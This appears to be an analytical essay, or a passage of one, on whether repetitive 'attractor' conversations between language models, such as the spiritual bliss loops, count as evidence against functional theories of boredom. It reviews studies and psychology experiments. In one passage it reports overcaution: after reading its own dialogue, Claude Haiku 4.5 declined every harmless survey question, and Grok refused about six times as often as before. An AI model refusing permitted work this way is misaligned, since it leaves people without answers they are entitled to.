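# Conversational attractor states as a test of theories that treat boredom as a signal to switch

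## Two models talking without a task, and the question about boredom

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Most people use one as a chatbot to get something done, but experimenters can also connect two models and give them no task. Many of these conversations stop moving to new subjects, and the models thank each other, drift into spiritual language or say goodbye over and over. The pattern drew wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic described it in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. A system card is the report on safety and behaviour that accompanies a model's release.

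Boredom is relevant because a person in the same position would probably change the subject or walk away. Psychologists who hold a functional theory of boredom define it by what it does for an agent, chiefly prompting a change of goal or activity. On that view, a speaker that spends dozens of turns on an exchange with nothing new in it seems to lack whatever prompts the change. Whether it does lack this depends a good deal on how these conversations come about.

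### How a script produces the conversation

A seed prompt is the instruction or opening message that starts a conversation between models. An informal study on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, used five seed prompts, all open invitations to talk about anything, alongside the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant". A script sends the seed prompt to model A, passes A's reply to model B, passes B's reply back to A, and so on, storing each reply. No human contributes after the seed prompt. The exchange ends after a set number of turns, which was 30 in that study. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) used 20 for debates on assigned topics.

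Chat models normally talk to a user, and a script that connects two models usually puts each one's messages where the user's would go, which can confuse the other. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reported that Claude Sonnet and Haiku models often don't identify the other speaker as Claude unless a system prompt explains the set-up.

A model has no memory of its own between turns. At each turn, the script gives it the whole transcript, and the model computes its next message from that text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change during the conversation. Any signal that the last ten turns were much alike therefore has to be computed again from the transcript at every turn. Repetitive messages also make up a growing share of the transcript. If the models start thanking each other at turn 15, about half the messages are thanks by turn 30.

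*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler setup. Two older models exchanged messages with no instructions, each reading only the other's latest output and writing at most 50 new tokens per message (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of these conversations also ended in repetition, so a loop can form without a long memory. But because neither model saw more than one earlier message, neither could have registered repetition across many turns. Their loops are therefore poor evidence about whether a model that can see the whole history would respond to repetition.

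In a transcript that Anthropic presents as representative, two copies of Claude Opus 4 greet each other and propose comparing how they process information and handle uncertainty. By the middle, they are describing the conversation as consciousness celebrating itself and praising each other's descriptions. Near the end, one offers a few lines of gratitude and a namaste with folded hands, and the other returns it. One then sends only the bracketed note "Silence", and the other answers with a bracketed note about stillness. The script relays these notes like any other message.

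Self-play is a conversation between two instances of the same model, and mixed-play is one between two different models. A model ordinarily picks each token with some randomness, so the same seed prompt can lead to different conversations, which makes it notable when they end up alike. An attractor state, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, is a pattern of conversation that different runs move towards and then tend to stay in.

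Ko and Geiping tried to make the idea measurable by turning every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, subtracting the average for the topic, and comparing where each model's self-play debates ended. Their separation score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. All eight models in their table scored above one, which they take to mean that each has a region of its own. That threshold is too low, because the average squared distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of both sets. The ratio can therefore never fall below one, and two sets with the same spread and the same centre would score two. Four of the eight models scored less than two. The better evidence in the paper is that debates started from a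 shared region and then separated by model, and that repeated runs reached similar endpoints. Even so, an endpoint shows only where a run was at turn 20, not whether it would have stayed there.

Most of the models in these experiments have also been through post-training, the training after text prediction that shapes a model into an assistant with a stable manner. Maiti and colleagues used base models, which have not. Post-training may supply the manner that a loop exaggerates. Bowman and Fish discuss this possibility in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, thinks models learn during post-training to take conversations in a warmer and more open-hearted direction, though he does not claim to know why.

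### What would count as a switching signal

A switching signal is an internal state that grows in response to the current activity yielding less, and that makes a change of activity more likely. It need not be felt.

Researchers have built artificial agents that work roughly this way. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) gives a formal account of boredom for agents that learn a model of their world, and reports that agents with boredom consistently outperformed other curious agents at learning it. The result holds whether or not those agents felt anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions interpret situations in a context-sensitive way and then reorganise processing across several systems. A switching signal only needs to track one quantity and shift one tendency, so a model could have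 one without meeting their standard for emotion.

The word "boredom" is used in two nearly opposite senses. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (2025), a post on Tim Kellogg's blog narrated by an AI agent called Strix, uses it as shorthand for a lone model's slide into near-identical outputs, and leaves open whether anything experiences it. In functional theories, boredom is what gets an agent out of such repetition. A repetitive transcript could therefore count as a case of boredom in the post's sense and as a sign of its absence for a functional theorist, even if both agree about what the model did.

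Statements about boredom are weak evidence as well. In the Alignment Forum study, a copy of xAI's model Grok, prompted to play a human user, wrote that it was bored out of its mind at work and wanted help with a spreadsheet. It wrote this in character and near the start, before the conversation could have become dull. The experimenter can also introduce the word. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding agents in a simulated world with a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and ran five more agents without the file to test its effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models' reports about their motivation separately from their choices and effort, because a report may not predict what a model later does.

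A conversation can seem to change activity when only its wording changes. In one conversation from the Alignment Forum study, two copies of OLMo, an open model, keep exchanging farewells about harbours, tides and guiding stars, each worded differently.

A real change of subject need not come from a switching signal either. Some of the runs by Maiti and colleagues that never settled into repetition jumped to code snippets or numerical data, which looks more like noise than a response to anything. In one of Kellogg's experiments, GPT-5 invented a programming language, wrote a story in five parts and did memory exercises, but it was following its own plan. Evidence for a signal would have to show that a change of subject becomes more likely as the exchange yields less.

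### From the loop to the missing signal

No published paper appears to apply a functional theory of boredom to loops between models. The closest work is an informal experiment on single models, *Does AI Get Bored?* (Kellogg, 2025). Kellogg told various models that they had ten hours to use however they liked. He measured time in tokens, so a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens had seven hours left after writing 30,000. The only reply a model received was the time remaining. Many models fell into what he calls collapse, long runs of messages that repeated the one before. Kellogg gives two caricatured readings of collapse, that it is what boredom looks like in a language model or that it is only the most likely next text, and does not choose between them.

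Work on other agents without a task gives mixed results. The agents of Cloos and colleagues climbed hills, built towers and staged simplified versions of sports such as bowling over thirty hours, though the set-up cleared their working context every hour and kept only their files. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), by contrast, self-directed agents spent 27.3 percent of all turns rereading files they had already read. These agents had files and tools and no conversational partner, so neither result transfers directly to two models talking. What a theory of boredom implies for a farewell loop is therefore an inference from the theory, and so is the argument that such loops count against a switching signal. Set out in full, that argument runs:

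1. An agent with a switching signal leaves an activity whose returns have fallen.
2. In the loop, returns have fallen.
3. The agent could leave.
4. It stays.
5. So it has no switching signal.

If step 1 holds without exception, the conclusion follows. But a switching signal, by definition, only makes a change more likely, so the conclusion depends on how strong the signal is and how long the loop lasts. Suppose the signal gave every turn a one in five chance of a new subject, independently of the other turns. A loop would then survive twenty turns about 1 percent of the time, and seeing many such loops would be strong evidence against a signal of that strength. With a chance of one in fifty, two loops in three would last that long, so seeing them would be much weaker evidence against the signal.

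Step 4 is hard to dispute where the transcripts show it, but one could resist the conclusion by denying step 2. The argument depends on the return to the model, and a reader who finds the fortieth thank-you empty is judging the return to a reader. One commenter on the Alignment Forum study pointed out that people change topics partly because needs such as hunger and sleep rise and fall. A model in a text exchange has no such needs. If all it gets from a turn is producing a fitting reply, the fortieth thank-you may yield as much as the fourth. It is difficult, though, to define a return for a model without choosing the definition to suit the answer.

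Step 3 is open to doubt because the script doesn't let a model end the conversation. If a model says goodbye, the script passes the message to its partner and prompts the partner to reply. Anthropic found that when copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase began. However, this objection applies only to leaving the conversation, because the script doesn't prevent a model from changing the subject.

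Step 1 could also be false because a signal exists but something stronger outweighs it. The obvious candidate is feedback between the speakers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander argues that a bias too slight to notice in a single reply can grow very large when each reply builds on the last. He uses this to explain the spiritual content and does not discuss a switching signal, so the idea that feedback outweighs such a signal is an addition to his account. The idea can be tested by giving the model a partner that does not echo the pattern. If a signal is being outweighed, the model should then change the subject more often as the exchange goes stale. If returns never fell in the first place, a change of partner might still bring new subjects, but their timing would not depend on staleness.

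## What the recorded conversations show

A conversation between models can keep the same subject, style or wording. Changing activity in a conversation normally means changing the subject, so persistence of subject is the most direct evidence about whether a model has a switching signal. Most published numbers measure style or wording instead, which can make a conversation look more or less stuck than it is.

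### Subject, style and wording

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) connected two copies of the same model, opened with "Hello!" and let them exchange 60 messages. Their example transcripts show that subject, style and wording can easily vary independently.

Two copies of Grok 4.3 began by discussing how ideas spread from one discipline to another and ended up following an apparently invented lawsuit about a flood. In the excerpts from the middle and end, every message opens with "Let's stay inside the flood docket" and then adds a new development in the case, such as an expert hearing, a certification order or an appeal over sanctions.

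By the end of the conversation between two copies of Qwen3 235B, the subject, style and wording had almost stopped changing. Each copy opened its message with the same three short lines ("Forever in the quiet. Always. Yes."), followed by a line about silence that differed slightly between the two. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, did change activity. They turned a poem into an origin myth and later offered each other help with making a PDF, but their style stayed obliging throughout.

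Literal repetition shows that the subject hasn't changed, but messages can also stay on one subject while their wording changes, as in the OLMo farewells about harbours and tides. A consistent style is weaker evidence of this, since a speaker can discuss gardening and then taxes in the same warm tone.

An agent with a working switching signal would stay on a subject for as long as it was rewarding, so staying is not a failure in itself. The Grok conversation may still have been rewarding, if a new event in the lawsuit counts as a reward. That is harder to say of the Qwen conversation. The most useful conversations for testing a theory of boredom are those that stay on one subject without adding anything new.

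### How many conversations reach the spiritual state

Anthropic used the name "spiritual bliss attractor" for the drift of Claude Opus 4 self-play conversations into gratitude, spiritual language, emoji and near-silence. Ko and Geiping, summarising Anthropic's data, put the share at upward of 90 percent of self-play conversations. They describe a path from philosophical exploration through mutual gratitude to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. The single figure does not show how many conversations reached the last stage, so it is safer to read it as the share that started along this path.

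Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for the same drift in seven models from six labs, with five dialogues per model. They used a scale of six phases:

1. plain, informational talk
2. reflection on the conversation itself
3. discussion of consciousness and reality
4. gratitude
5. spiritual or meditative language
6. "symbolic compression", in which messages shrink to emoji, symbols and scraps of prose

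A model acting as judge read each finished transcript and assigned it a phase, and the researchers counted phases 5 and 6 as bliss.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached bliss within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 remained mostly in the earlier phases. Excluding Haiku, 21 of the 30 dialogues ended in bliss. At most 20 of those came from the four models that settled there, so at least one came from Grok or GPT-4.1 nano.

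The late messages in the bliss transcripts have very little content. Copies of Gemini sent each other the single word "Presence" in brackets, and copies of DeepSeek kept mentioning that they had met. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was complete, and a later message thanked the other speaker for an extraordinary journey.

A second judge labelled the whole dialogue using a sliding window of 14 messages that moved forward two messages at a time. This gives better evidence that models stay in this state than a single reading at the last turn would. A model that enters bliss in the first half and never leaves spends at least 30 messages there. However, the phases track tone and theme, so two speakers could change subjects within a phase.

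The labels have several weaknesses. The scale comes from a source that isn't peer-reviewed, a GitHub repository by a group called Recursive Labs. Recursive Labs classified dialogues with fixed rules and human review, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues condensed the criteria into a prompt for a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the whole transcripts and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the windows. Both are among the seven models whose dialogues they judged.

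The judges' instructions are also biased towards the finding. They describe the spiritual bliss attractor as a documented pattern in conversations between AIs, and the judges must choose which of its phases a conversation is in, with no option for a conversation that doesn't follow the pattern. The Grok conversation about the flood lawsuit therefore received the label "initialization", the phase meant for opening exchanges, after 60 messages. That conversation did get stuck, so "remained in the earlier phases" does not mean that a conversation avoided getting stuck.

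A conversation that winds down into goodbyes can also be mistaken for symbolic compression, because both produce short, repeated messages. To separate the two, the researchers accepted a phase 6 label only if at least four consecutive windows before the final run of identical messages had reached phase 4 or later. But phase 4 is gratitude, so two models that thank each other at length and then repeat a goodbye could pass this check without any spiritual content. The bliss count may therefore include some farewell loops.

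Lopez-Sola and colleagues also mapped the content of the messages and found that bliss dialogues occupy their own region of the map. The axis that separates bliss from other dialogues also separates the models from one another. From turn 20 onwards, differences between models account for 72 percent of the variation along that axis. Since the bliss dialogues come almost entirely from four models, the map can't be used to tell whether the region reflects a shared state or the habits of those four.

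### Words repeat while the topic drifts

The debates run by Ko and Geiping give the clearest evidence that wording and subject behave differently. They measured the overlap between consecutive turns with ROUGE-L, a score from zero (no overlap) to one (identical texts) based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap rose over the debate and levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to about 0.2. Vocabulary became less varied as the debates went on.

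Over the same turns, the debates moved steadily further from their opening topic. One transcript suggests that the models were not necessarily taking up new subjects as they repeated their words. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began by debating school uniforms and ended by praising each other's thoughtfulness and dedication in nearly the same sentences each turn. Distance from the opening topic increases whether models repeat praise like this or move on to a new subject such as astronomy.

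Late turns in the debates also contained more pleasantries and more elaboration of points already made. A judge model divided each message among eight kinds of argumentative move, one of which was social or transitional content with no argument. The share of this content rose from under 2 percent in GPT-4o mini's early turns to about 51 percent in its late ones. It rose from about 3 to 43 percent for Gemini Flash Lite, but only from about 3 to 11 percent for Grok 4.1. Across all the debates, direct rebuttal fell from 16 to 6 percent, while elaboration of an earlier claim rose from 16 to 35 percent.

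Ko and Geiping also report that the similarity in meaning between turns stayed flat or fell, which they take as a sign of continued diversity. This is plausible for Claude and Grok, whose turns share few word sequences. It is less convincing for models whose consecutive turns overlap by 0.7 or more, because a message that repeats most of the previous one has little room for new content.

How literally the models repeat themselves also depends on training. The informal Alignment Forum survey included copies of OLMo saved at different points in post-training, which began with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. An early copy from this stage repeated bullet points about safety policy and kept adding more postscripts. A later one discussed real topics, but every run got stuck alternating between two messages, repeated exactly.

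The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this stage, the conversations became more varied and included programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early checkpoints from the final stage, reinforcement learning, produced the richest conversations, on subjects such as gene editing and the vampire squid. At a later checkpoint, four out of five runs ended in sparse, Zen-like messages.

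Each checkpoint had only five runs, so the order of these changes could be partly accidental. The verbatim cycles are also weak evidence about boredom. If a model produces them at one stage of training but not at the next, the cause is more likely a fault in how it generates text at that stage. A missing switching signal would explain the cycles only if the later training had added one, which the survey doesn't test.

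A reader of the survey suggested measuring repetition by compression, since repetitive text compresses into a smaller file. The conversations of an open model called Trinity Large shrank by a factor of 57, compared with about 9 to 12 for recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The factor depends partly on how much text a file holds. It also measures only repeated wording, so two models that said goodbye 15 times in different words would get a low factor.

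### Each model's own pattern, and what a partner does to it

Ko and Geiping's debates covered 20 social and policy topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and the four-day working week. Each model received a system prompt that placed it in an online discussion forum and gave it a view to support or oppose. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 ran for 10 turns instead of 20 because of cost.

The researchers subtracted each topic's average before comparing endpoints, so their attractor regions mainly reflect style. A model could have a very distinct region and still change the subject often.

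The reported separation scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The table's first column of figures shows a second reported score, equal to the separation score minus one, which compares the nearest rival's distance from a model's centre with the model's own spread. For the four models whose second score is below one, the rival's endpoints are closer, on average, to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints are.

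| Model | Rival's distance from the centre, relative to own spread | Spread across topics at the last turn, relative to the first | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
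| Grok 4.1 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

In the middle column of figures, a value below one means that a model's debates on different topics were closer together at the last turn than at the first. This was true of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. The other five models' debates ended further apart than they began. The word "attractor" suggests that different starting points lead to the same place, and by this measure only three of the eight models behave that way.

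Two checks support the claim that the patterns belong to the models. In one, Ko and Geiping dropped the opposing roles and called both speakers discussants, and the models still drifted apart from a common start. In the other, they repeated some of the debates three times, and the repeats ended in similar places. The first check shows that the patterns do not depend on having a side to argue, but the discussants still had an assigned topic, so we can't tell what would happen without one.

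In mixed-play, the models influenced each other unequally. Suppose Claude Haiku debates Nemotron about zoos. The researchers drew a line between the points where each model ended when it debated zoos with itself. They then measured how far along that line each model ended in the mixed debate, where zero is its own usual endpoint and one is its partner's. Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and it moved each of its five partners more than they moved it, although its lead over Qwen 3.5 was within the margin of error.

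GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. But they report only one pairing that includes it, with GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, and one pairing is not enough to show that it is malleable in general.

Some of the pull would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's usual endpoint, its next debate will tend to end nearer to that endpoint whoever the partner is. This can't explain all of the pull, because Gemini Flash's endpoints vary the least and it still moved more than halfway towards its partners. The models also converged only partly, ending on average 24 percent closer together than their separate self-play debates had. The two GPT models ended 68 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart.

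Haiku's partners devoted about 15 percentage points more of their messages to commenting on the conversation than they did in self-play. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, Haiku kept asking whether the two speakers had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite took up the same self-examination and praised Haiku for it. The conversation shifted partly in subject, from phones to the debate itself, and became something close to a meta-loop, a coherent but circular discussion of the conversation.

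Prompts could keep GPT-5.2 on a chosen subject much more easily than they could change its style. In the informal survey, its self-play tended towards engineering, with versioned notebooks, rules and protocols. When the experimenters asked for a conversation about climbing, the two copies began normally but still ended in an endless loop. A system prompt that forbade the engineering habits delayed them, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision system. Given both the ban and the instruction to discuss climbing, the copies stayed on the subject in all three runs but discussed it like engineers diagnosing a chain of failures.

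### How much the prompt decides

The studies gave their models quite different instructions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each speaker that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another, that it had complete freedom, and that it should engage authentically and pursue whatever emerged. Telling the speakers that they are two AIs gives them a reason to begin with reflection on the conversation and talk of consciousness, which are phases 2 and 3 of the study's scale. In the example transcripts, the first messages from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both remark on two AI systems meeting.

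These results don't show a consistent decline of the spiritual state in later Claude models. Sonnet 4.5, which came after Opus 4, still reached it, while Haiku 4.5, from the same generation as Sonnet 4.5 and given the same prompt, mostly did not. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is mixed. The informal survey found that it got less stuck than other models in open conversation. But in a debate that Ko and Geiping selected as an example, it moved within 10 turns from argument to messages such as "Stillness shared" and finally "Here.", even though it had been assigned a topic and a side to argue.

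Anthropic returned to self-play with a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported its observations of these open-ended conversations in a new section of its *System Card* (2026) called "Impressions". Anthropic describes the section as largely qualitative and explains that formal evaluations often miss subtler aspects of a model's character. It released the model only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, so most outside researchers could not try other prompts on it. Unless the prompt and the judge are the same across versions, a difference between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.5 could come from the model or from the set-up.

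The best evidence on prompts comes from a smaller experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five of its ordinary dialogues reached bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues then kept the framing prompt but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem, and none of those three dialogues reached bliss. If the opening made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three of these eight dialogues that did not reach bliss were exactly the three that opened with arithmetic. Nor did two further dialogues reach bliss when the prompt cast the speakers as tax accountants, who were honest in one dialogue and helped clients evade tax in the other.

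The researchers suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. Their results fit that poorly, since three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the attractor and one opening message kept DeepSeek out. They call the arithmetic dialogues maths drills. If the copies kept drilling to the end, they still settled on a subject, and the opening only changed which one.

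After a long conversation in one state, most of these models could also change activity when someone else proposed it. To measure the effects of the conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues had the models read each completed 60-message dialogue before answering a question on something else. Six of the models answered survey items about the world. Gemini and DeepSeek, which had both reached bliss, refused harmless questions no more often than before, but Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many as before.

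Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. It answered all 42 questions in a worldview survey when shown no dialogue, but declined every one when shown its own dialogue. In the reply the researchers print, it explained that the conversation had shown how little it could be certain about.

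## What functional theories of boredom predict

The six functional theories most directly relevant to repetitive conversations largely agree that boredom pushes an agent towards some other activity. They disagree about what triggers boredom, so the same conversational loop can trigger it under one theory but not another. The theories were developed for people, animals and learning machines, so the predictions for language models are inferences.

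### Fading feelings

*On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) argues that emotional reactions weaken with time, and that boredom arises as they weaken. A couple on honeymoon, for example, are intensely happy at first. As the happiness fades, they grow bored with lounging around and talking to one person, and they go back to work. The paper uses this account to fill a gap in earlier theories of emotion. Those theories explain how emotions help people pursue a goal (anger, for example, signals an obstacle that might still be overcome), but not why people drop a goal when nothing has gone wrong.

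A change in the agent's own response therefore triggers boredom. This can happen during a pleasant activity as well as a dull one, although some reactions take much longer to fade than others. Boredom pushes the agent towards something different, though the agent need not know what. Someone bored by a funny film might want a sad one, because whatever differs from their current state appeals to them. Bench and Lench also distinguish boredom from apathy. An apathetic person is dissatisfied too, but considers the situation hopeless and doesn't look for an alternative.

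If two models had emotional responses of this kind, their gratitude should fade, and one of them should then change the subject. The theory also implies that the new subject should have a different emotional tone. Spiritual bliss conversations are warm, so the models should turn to something like a disagreement or a sad story. Bench and Lench also suggest that people show when they are bored, for instance by rolling their eyes, which may prompt others to help change the situation. In a text exchange, a bored speaker would have to show this in words, perhaps by remarking that the conversation is going in circles. A meta-loop can contain many such remarks without the conversation changing.

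Bench and Lench later tested the theory in three experiments, published in *Emotion* in 2019. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes these experiments. Lench (2016) had already reported in *The meaning of boredom* that bored participants were more likely to choose new unpleasant pictures than familiar pleasant ones.

The participants, mostly college students, looked at the same pictures repeatedly and then chose which pictures to see next. In the first experiment, 55 students chose between neutral pictures like those they had been viewing and new, unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches or dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant pictures, and students who reported more boredom were more likely to do so. But the unpleasant pictures were also the only real change available, so it's unclear whether students wanted something new or were interested in something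 unpleasant.

The second experiment had better controls. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people to view repeated neutral pictures for about 12 minutes, only briefly, or not at all. Everyone then chose between two new sets, one neutral and one unpleasant. The bored group chose the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty, which statistically explained part of the difference in choices.

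In the third experiment, 145 people viewed pictures that were either pleasant or unpleasant, and either strongly or mildly arousing. They then chose among four new sets: one more pleasant, one more unpleasant, one neutral and one similar to what they had just seen. Over 70 percent picked a set that differed from the earlier pictures, but three of the four sets differed, so people choosing at random would have done so 75 percent of the time. The direction of the choices is better evidence of a preference for change. People bored by pleasant pictures often chose the more unpleasant set, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to choose the more pleasant one.

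Texas A&M University's press release *Feeling bored?* describes bored participants in all three experiments as choosing unfamiliar experiences. But in the second and third experiments, every set was unfamiliar, and the sets differed in emotional tone. Bench told Dolan that by "novel" he means different in feeling from the current state. By that standard, a warm farewell about tides is not novel if it follows an equally warm one about harbours.

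Bored people seem less willing to seek a change when it would be very unpleasant. In an earlier experiment that Bench and Lench review, only a small portion of bored participants chose a film that would provoke intense negative emotions over a questionnaire about everyday events. The picture experiments recorded only one choice per person and did not test whether the change relieved boredom. They support the idea that boredom pushes people away from sameness, but they don't show that the push is strong enough to end every repetitive activity.

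### Engagement that falls short

In *The Good of Boredom*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou compares boredom with pain. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't sense the harm. He argues that boredom similarly signals that a situation does not fit a person's interests and moves them towards something more meaningful. Without the capacity for boredom, people would not notice monotony or try to escape it.

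This comes close to describing an agent in a loop, although an agent might also stay in one for other reasons. The signal can be hard to see when it works. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, suspect that people who claim never to be bored respond well to boredom. Two models with an effective signal might therefore have a varied conversation in which neither mentions boredom.

Elpidorou's later paper, *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, defines the trigger more exactly. An agent is satisfactorily engaged if it is paying attention to its situation and finds the mental effort of doing so acceptable. Boredom arises when the agent wants such engagement but lacks it, and it leads the agent to try to restore that engagement. Elpidorou defines boredom as this whole role, from trigger to attempted change, much as one might define a chair by its use rather than its material. A machine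 could therefore be bored if something in it played that role.

Under this definition, a model in a loop is not bored, however dull its messages are, unless something in it attempts to move it from unsatisfactory to satisfactory engagement. The attempt does not have to succeed. Elpidorou gives the example of a tedious meeting that nobody can leave, where boredom lasts until the situation changes or the boredom turns into something like apathy or resignation.

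According to Elpidorou, people can also relieve boredom without changing activity, by rethinking the value of what they are doing or turning it into a game. On that reading, the OLMo copies that kept finding new nautical images for goodbye and the Grok copies that kept adding events to their flood lawsuit might have been making their exchanges more engaging. The loops that fit the theory worst neither change the subject nor elaborate on it, such as the Qwen conversation in which each message opened with the same three lines.

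Elpidorou holds that repetition alone need not cause boredom, since rituals and comedy routines can gain meaning from it. He also distinguishes boredom from frustration, which motivates an agent to keep trying to overcome an obstacle. A speaker that says goodbye again because the conversation has not ended is still pursuing the same goal, so it is behaving more like a frustrated person than a bored one.

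Westgate and Wilson (2018) propose that people get bored when they can't pay attention to an activity or can't find meaning in it, and that either problem is enough to cause boredom. On their account, people can't pay attention when an activity demands much less or much more than they can bring to it, and they can't find meaning in it when it serves none of their current goals. Elpidorou describes the theory as a mix of cognitive and existential views.

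Across 14 studies, 1,364 people rated how bored they were by various activities, how hard they found it to concentrate and how meaningful the activity felt. Difficulty concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom separately, and people were most bored when both were present. These ratings can't show what caused what, but Westgate and Wilson found similar results when they changed the difficulty of a task or made it more meaningful by attaching a donation to charity.

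A loop of one-word messages demands very little of a model that can write a legal drama, so it should meet the attention trigger. A farewell loop could also meet the meaning trigger, since the goodbyes after the first serve no obvious goal. Westgate and Wilson also predict that a bored person with too little to do should look for something complex and interesting, while one who is overwhelmed should prefer something easy and familiar. Two models bored by a farewell loop should therefore take up a harder subject, or at least make their farewells harder to write.

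Poor attention may be partly a result of boredom as well as a cause of it. Danckert and Elpidorou's *In search of boredom* (2023) discusses a study that compared people's boredom with their errors on a task requiring sustained attention. Boredom ratings at the start were unrelated to early errors. After the first block of trials, errors predicted boredom, and later boredom also predicted errors. A drop in the quality of a model's messages would therefore not show whether boredom or poor attention came first.

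Danckert and Elpidorou also argue that earlier theories each capture only part of boredom. For example, regular family meals can be meaningful without being new, and drone operators report boredom even while paying attention. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that a gap between desired and actual engagement triggers boredom. An agent monitors how engaged it is and compares this with the range it wants or expects. Boredom signals that its engagement is outside that range, either because the activity offers too little or because it is too much to follow.

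On this theory, the same loop could bore an agent that expected a debate and satisfy one that expected a meditation. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest testing this in people by changing their expectations before giving them tasks that vary in repetitiveness. An experimenter could do something similar with models by telling some in the seed prompt to expect a lively discussion and others to expect quiet reflection. If the theory applied, the models told to expect a discussion should leave a repetitive exchange sooner. That result would be hard to interpret, though, because those models may keep discussing only because they are following instructions.

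The theory also implies that an agent with no expectations about engagement, or no way of monitoring it, cannot be bored. Danckert and Elpidorou consider whether designers should want a machine that can be bored, and suggest that such a robot would be a less efficient worker but a more independent learner.

### Better things to do, and a rule for leaving

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that boredom depends on what else an agent could be doing. *Inattention over time-on-task*, a paper on why people turn to other media during a task, summarises their reasoning. People can do only a few things at once, so doing one thing means giving up the value of others. The value of continuing with a task generally falls over time, while the value of the alternatives rises. Boredom signals this growing opportunity cost and leads people to shift their attention. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity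 Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) models boredom and mental fatigue formally in the same terms.

Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment that directly tested the effect of alternatives on boredom. Two groups spent time in a room with only their thoughts for entertainment. One room was empty, and the other contained activities, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that participants could see but were not allowed to touch. People in the room with the activities reported more boredom, as Kurzban and colleagues would predict, though Danckert and Elpidorou point out that the activities may also have raised expectations. Many participants broke the rules, either by using the forbidden objects or, in the empty room, by getting up and pacing.

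Experiments with electric shocks fit the theory less well. When experimenters left people alone in an empty room with a device that gave electric shocks, some chose to shock themselves. They had already felt the shock and had said they would pay to avoid it, so curiosity about the sensation can't fully explain the choice. In later studies, people shocked themselves more often when bored than when sad. Danckert and Elpidorou say this can be read as a response to high opportunity costs, but they concede it is unclear why such costs should lead to self-harm. An empty room also offers few alternatives, so a theory based on the value of alternatives would seem to predict little boredom there.

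They also object that rising opportunity costs are not specific to boredom, since effort and fatigue signal them too. They add that the theory has trouble explaining why people who are often bored, and know that they want to do something else, fail to start anything.

The marginal value theorem, a rule from foraging theory, illustrates this dependence on alternatives. Under the theorem, an animal feeding on a patch of berries should leave when the patch yields less per minute than the animal could get on average elsewhere, counting travel time. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* relates this reasoning to the search for information, and suggests that states such as curiosity and boredom may signal the value of information.

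Suppose that turn n of a conversation yields 10 × 0.7^n units of novelty, so the first five turns yield 7, 4.9, 3.43, 2.40 and 1.68 units. The outside rate is the return per turn that the agent could expect from its best alternative. The agent leaves before the first turn that would yield less than the outside rate. If the outside rate is 2, it leaves after turn 4, because turn 5 would yield only 1.68.

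The agent would get an outside rate of about 2 if every new subject followed the same curve and each change of subject took five turns with no novelty. Four turns on a subject yield 17.7 units in total, which averages 1.97 units per turn over nine turns, including the five spent changing subject. No other length of stay gives a higher average.

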